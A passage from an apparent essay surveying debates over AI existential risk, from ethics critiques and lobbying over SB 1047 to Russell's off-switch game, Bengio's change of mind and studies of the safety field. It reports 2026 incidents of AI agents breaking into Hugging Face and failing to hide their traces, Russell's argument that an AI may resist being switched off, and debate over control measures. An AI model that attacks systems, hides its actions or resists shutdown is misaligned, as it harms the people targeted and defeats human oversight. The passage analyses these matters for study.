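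Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. But this example was chosen with hindsight, and confident predictions that a technology is far off are sometimes right, as with fusion power.

In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He held to his main view, and later supported it with a better argument than the poll. He proposed that certain achievements would serve as canaries in the coal mine, and that people would have ample time to design off-switches after the first canary collapsed. So he at least named something that could change his mind. The weakness in his argument is the claim of "ample time",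 because it assumes that people will recognise the warning and act on it. OpenAI missed such a warning in May 2026, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy was sound, but the companies have since worked hard to sell both together.

### A distraction from present harms

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups of researchers who all said they were making AI good for society. Each had organised around a different fear: extinction for AI safety researchers, inequality for researchers on fair machine learning, and physical accidents for engineers of robots and self-driving vehicles. The groups had little to do with one another, and the AI safety researchers had no conference of their own.

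Timnit Gebru belonged to the second group. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial programs for classifying faces by sex made mistakes on up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues, warned about the energy large language models use, the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet, and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding. Gebru was an insider when she gave this warning. She was a leader of Google's team on ethical AI, and she lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute with her managers over the paper.

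The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a pause and asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* reprints the passage. The letter's first footnote cited the stochastic parrots paper by Gebru, Bender and their co-authors, who objected to the letter within days. They replied that the concern should be what companies were doing now, such as exploiting workers and taking data, and that "powerful digital minds" were imaginary.

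In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) state the general argument that a preoccupation with unlikely but enormous disasters draws limited talent, money and attention away from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people. On this view, justice has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risk.

The argument also depends on the premise that the resources would otherwise have gone to those present harms. This is doubtful for money. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had not funded AI safety, they would probably have given the money to their other causes, such as global health, rather than to audits of face recognition. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the premise for public attention by showing news headlines to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. They reported in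 2025 that headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiment covered ordinary readers, and legislators with little time may behave differently.

Talent is harder to assess, but ethics research has not been crowded out of the conferences. Roytburg and Miller looked at papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and counted 2,959 that used only ethics vocabulary and 2,874 that used only safety vocabulary.

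The critics have better evidence for a narrower complaint, that warnings about future AI were ranked above warnings about existing systems. After leaving Google in 2023, Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. Google parted with Gebru, and then with her co-lead Margaret Mitchell, while continuing to fund AGI safety research at DeepMind. A company can more easily tolerate a warning about a future system than a paper criticizing what it sells. Google's treatment of two people cannot prove that this is true of companies in general, and OpenAI also put products ahead of its Superalignment team, but it is what we would expect if commercial interests influenced which warnings companies accepted.

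In 2024 Gebru went further, arguing with the philosopher Émile Torres that AI safety has its intellectual roots in a second wave of eugenics, running through a "bundle" of seven movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up this history and adds that companies wrote their own safety frameworks without consulting the communities their systems affect. An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, and many worried researchers have no tie to any of the seven movements. The point about consultation does not depend on the history, because even a correct estimate of the risk of extinction gives a company no special right to decide how much of that risk other people should bear.

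### Marketing, or a bid for friendly rules

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and promises of paradise as two versions of the same sales pitch, since both assume that the product is astonishingly powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel had already coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes its dramatic claims from the publicity it attacks.

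The usual reply is that the worry is older than the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of their "dominance" would come "nearer and nearer". Stephen Hawking, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark were not selling AI when they published a warning together in 2014. The companies may still have exploited the fear later.

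The companies' responses to actual bills are a better test. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and to maintain the ability to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. The governor vetoed it.

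OpenAI favoured regulation in general but resisted SB 1047, which fits the interest explanation fairly well. Companies can also object to a bill because it is badly written, though, and several academics without shares in OpenAI opposed this one too. The claim that the extinction warnings are a bid for friendly regulation does not explain why the three scientists, the best-known people giving those warnings, campaigned for a law that most of the companies did not want.

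The suspicion that the warnings are marketing probably lasts because they have been so successful. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Their paper, *AI going rogue?*, examines the scholarly literature for the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk, which is a more productive line of criticism than guessing at motives.

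### A technology that spreads slowly

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It was the most developed alternative to the insiders' view of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they did not mean that AI is trivial.

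Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an invention's effects come long after the invention itself. A laboratory may find a new method in months, but turning it into dependable products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to rearrange their work around those products. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings, decades after the first power stations. Hospitals and banks, where mistakes do the most harm, are especially slow to change. If AI follows this course, people will have years to notice and correct faults. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that normal technologies can still be unpredictable.

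*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. AI's effects could arrive gradually even if it were not continuous with those technologies. The reply also rejects their view of AI as a tool that people can control without any technical breakthrough.

The events of 2026 also showed that slow adoption protects people only from harms that happen after they put AI in charge of something. Nobody had yet adopted the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They were still being tested, and they needed only an internet connection to break in.

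Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had given too little weight to "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others, and so had underestimated how fast it could improve at hacking.

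They kept the rest of their view. They argued that security practitioners were right to see the incidents mainly as security failures, and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They expected an extra dollar to do more good if spent on control, which limits what an agent can do regardless of its goals, than on alignment. They also wanted laws making AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies are run. They were cautiously optimistic that, with such investment, control could keep up with capability.

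They also said that the incidents supported their "continuity hypothesis", that dangerous behaviour appears while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were discovered when they were far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". This is partly right, but OpenAI was slow to notice its agents, and Anthropic found its own, quieter incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement. If agents get caught because they are clumsy, more skilful ones will give less warning, so the hypothesis offers less reassurance about the agents people would most want it to cover.

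### Stuart Russell's reasons

Russell began thinking about the problem before any frontier company existed. The first edition of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, published in the mid-1990s, had a short section called "What if we do succeed?" that ended without a firm conclusion. By 2013 he had reached one and was stating it publicly.

His argument starts from the same problem as the cleaning robot and the vase, an objective that leaves out something people care about. He adds that a more capable machine will sacrifice that thing more thoroughly, and his argument does not involve machines becoming conscious or malevolent. Dafoe and Russell locate the risk in "the unpredictability and potential irreversibility of deploying an optimization process" that is cleverer than the people who set its goal. Russell's own example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to resist being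 switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Altman made the same point about survival in 2015.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. He and his Berkeley colleagues worked out the simplest case in 2017, as a game about an off-switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 40 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing her 30. If it goes ahead, it can expect 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30, or 12 points. If it switches itself off, it gets nothing. If it lets her decide, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the robot can expect 0.6 × 40, or 24 points. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

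A robot gains from asking its owner only if it is uncertain whether its plan is good, which is why Russell wants the uncertainty built in. The owner also has to judge reasonably well. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 24 − 36e points, which falls below 12 once she is wrong more than a third of the time. A superhuman system might decide that people are wrong at least that often. Nobody has yet trained a large language model to be uncertain in quite this way, so Russell's solution remains much less developed than his account of the problem.

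He seems to have reached his view by taking the ideas in his own textbook seriously. Concern about risk did not draw him to AI, which he entered in the 1980s for other reasons. Funding doesn't explain his view either, because he began warning people three years before Open Philanthropy gave his Berkeley centre $5.5 million.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun are the three professors most closely associated with deep learning, and Bengio is the only one who did not take a job at a large technology company. In 2015 he told *Popular Science* that what worried people in his field was fear-mongering. Like thousands of others, he signed that year's mild open letter, and in 2017 he and his Montreal colleagues accepted a large grant from Open Philanthropy. He raised no alarm for six years after that, which is evidence against the idea that donors can simply buy such warnings.

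ChatGPT led Bengio to shorten his forecast for human-level AI in the months after its release in November 2022. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought it was "decades or even centuries away", and that he now believed it might take only years or a couple of decades. His reasoning about the danger changed much less. If such systems were a century away, somebody else could deal with them, but five years might not be long enough to find technical methods for making them safe, let alone to pass laws. He signed both the call for a pause and the extinction statement. In May 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

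He has since written about why he took so long to take seriously arguments he had known for years. He thinks researchers find it painful to believe that work they are proud of could do great harm. His explanation is plausible, though anyone who changes sides could say that psychology had kept them from accepting the evidence for their new view.

Bengio's case resembles Hinton's, except that a critic cannot attribute Bengio's alarm to an employer's publicity. He did acquire a stake later, when he founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn. LawZero aims to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and that could check what companies' agents are about to do. Bengio in effect agrees with Etzioni that intelligence need not bring autonomy, but he is alarmed that companies insist on combining the two.

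### Students who wanted to work on alignment

David Krueger brought the argument to Bengio's laboratory as a graduate student in 2013, a decade before Bengio spoke out. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls meeting more indifference than disagreement.

A department can keep students away from a subject without forbidding it, because students need a supervisor who thinks the question makes sense, reviewers who will accept the papers, and some prospect of a job. Krueger got some of this support from a company. While still a student, he co-authored DeepMind's 2018 proposal for AI assistants that help people judge difficult work. Universities opened up slowly, and Cambridge made him a professor in 2021. A student at Berkeley, where Russell taught, might have had a better experience.

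Other people worried about AI risk built their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Universities were falling behind anyway. Less than ten years ago, a professor could afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model, but few could now afford to train one at the frontier.

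A 2023 survey suggests what took the departments' place. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports what 329 people named, unprompted, among their four main influences. A university group came first, with 82 mentions, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 66. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing had 37 and Bostrom's had 12. Many of these people seem to have been persuaded in a student club, before they had a job that could make them insiders. For them, persuasion and selection into the field were two stages of one process, though students who join such a club are probably half convinced already.

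### Three studies of the field

Social scientists began to study the AI safety community around the time it became influential. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models to reduce AI risk, and then notices that the same community is shaping what legislators think.

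Ahmed and colleagues also describe how quickly money could enlarge the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded a grant-making body called the FTX Future Fund. That September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. Few funders invite criticism on that scale, but entrants had to persuade people who already held those views. The fund closed later that year when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt.

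The study describes the channels along which ideas and money travel, but doesn't measure how much they change what anyone studies. It deliberately leaves the rival AI ethics community for others to study, so it cannot show whether safety researchers are more inward-looking than their critics. Critics have networks too, and Ahmed did the work with colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Narayanan and Kapoor also worked.

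For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment. The search returned 2,666 results, and they added 117 papers by following references from eleven influential ones. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted these by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred images or mislabelled examples that cause a classifier to fail. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, included work on whether a system will let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that tying it to extinction drives away people who could contribute.

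Their method partly guaranteed the result, since a search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness to noise. They acknowledge leaving out forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, which is where worried researchers and companies publish much of their work. The review is good evidence that a large body of practical safety research exists without any reference to extinction, but it provides little evidence about what people at frontier companies or donor-funded institutes work on.

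Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities were. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, picked out possible safety and ethics papers by keyword, and had a language model check the selection. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking those who had co-written one.

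They found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about half if two camps of equal size mixed freely. They also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher could be linked by a chain of no more than five collaborations, against 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

The divide is real, but some of the numbers make it look deeper than it is. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the camps, and call the connection fragile. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53 per cent, which means a few prolific people connect almost any such network. Just over half of the authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields. Researchers who never write a paper together may also read each other's work, which a study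 of co-authorship would miss.

### The influence of companies and donors

None of the three studies recorded who funded each piece of research, so none can show directly that funding determined which problems researchers studied. They do show that most peer-reviewed safety research up to 2023 dealt with faults that engineers had studied for years, and that donors worried about extinction had not taken it over. Those donors' influence is easier to see in the institutions that Ahmed and colleagues describe, which trained people and set the agenda outside the journals.

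*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the companies' influence. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and leading American universities, and found that 1,178, about one in eight, were on safety and reliability. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. They covered less of what happens afterwards, when people use the models in medicine or finance, or grow dependent on a chatbot that flatters them.

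Both critics and defenders of the companies can use this finding. A company has obvious reasons to study how to make a model fit for sale and to avoid publishing evidence that a product already on sale is hurting its customers. But a sincerely worried engineer would also choose to work on alignment, so the pattern doesn't show whether the research is driven by conviction or self-interest. Published papers are also an imperfect guide because, as Strauss and colleagues note, companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves. They may know a good deal about flattery and dependence that they haven't published.

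This money also reaches university researchers, whichever camp they belong to. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that most computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had taken some from large technology companies, including professors who wrote about ethics. To learn how the money affects research, someone would have to match grants to papers and check whether researchers changed their subject after they were paid. Coefficient Giving's rapid expansion would make a good test if it and its grantees released the records.

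Outsiders seldom check the results of alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed the remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. The sample was very small, and Navaie was the only assessor. Still, if 28 per cent of all alignment papers had such a check, a random sample of ten would contain none only about 4 per cent of the time. Alignment researchers have to show that something will never happen, and one laboratory's failure to make it happen is weak evidence for that, especially when the laboratory sells the model.
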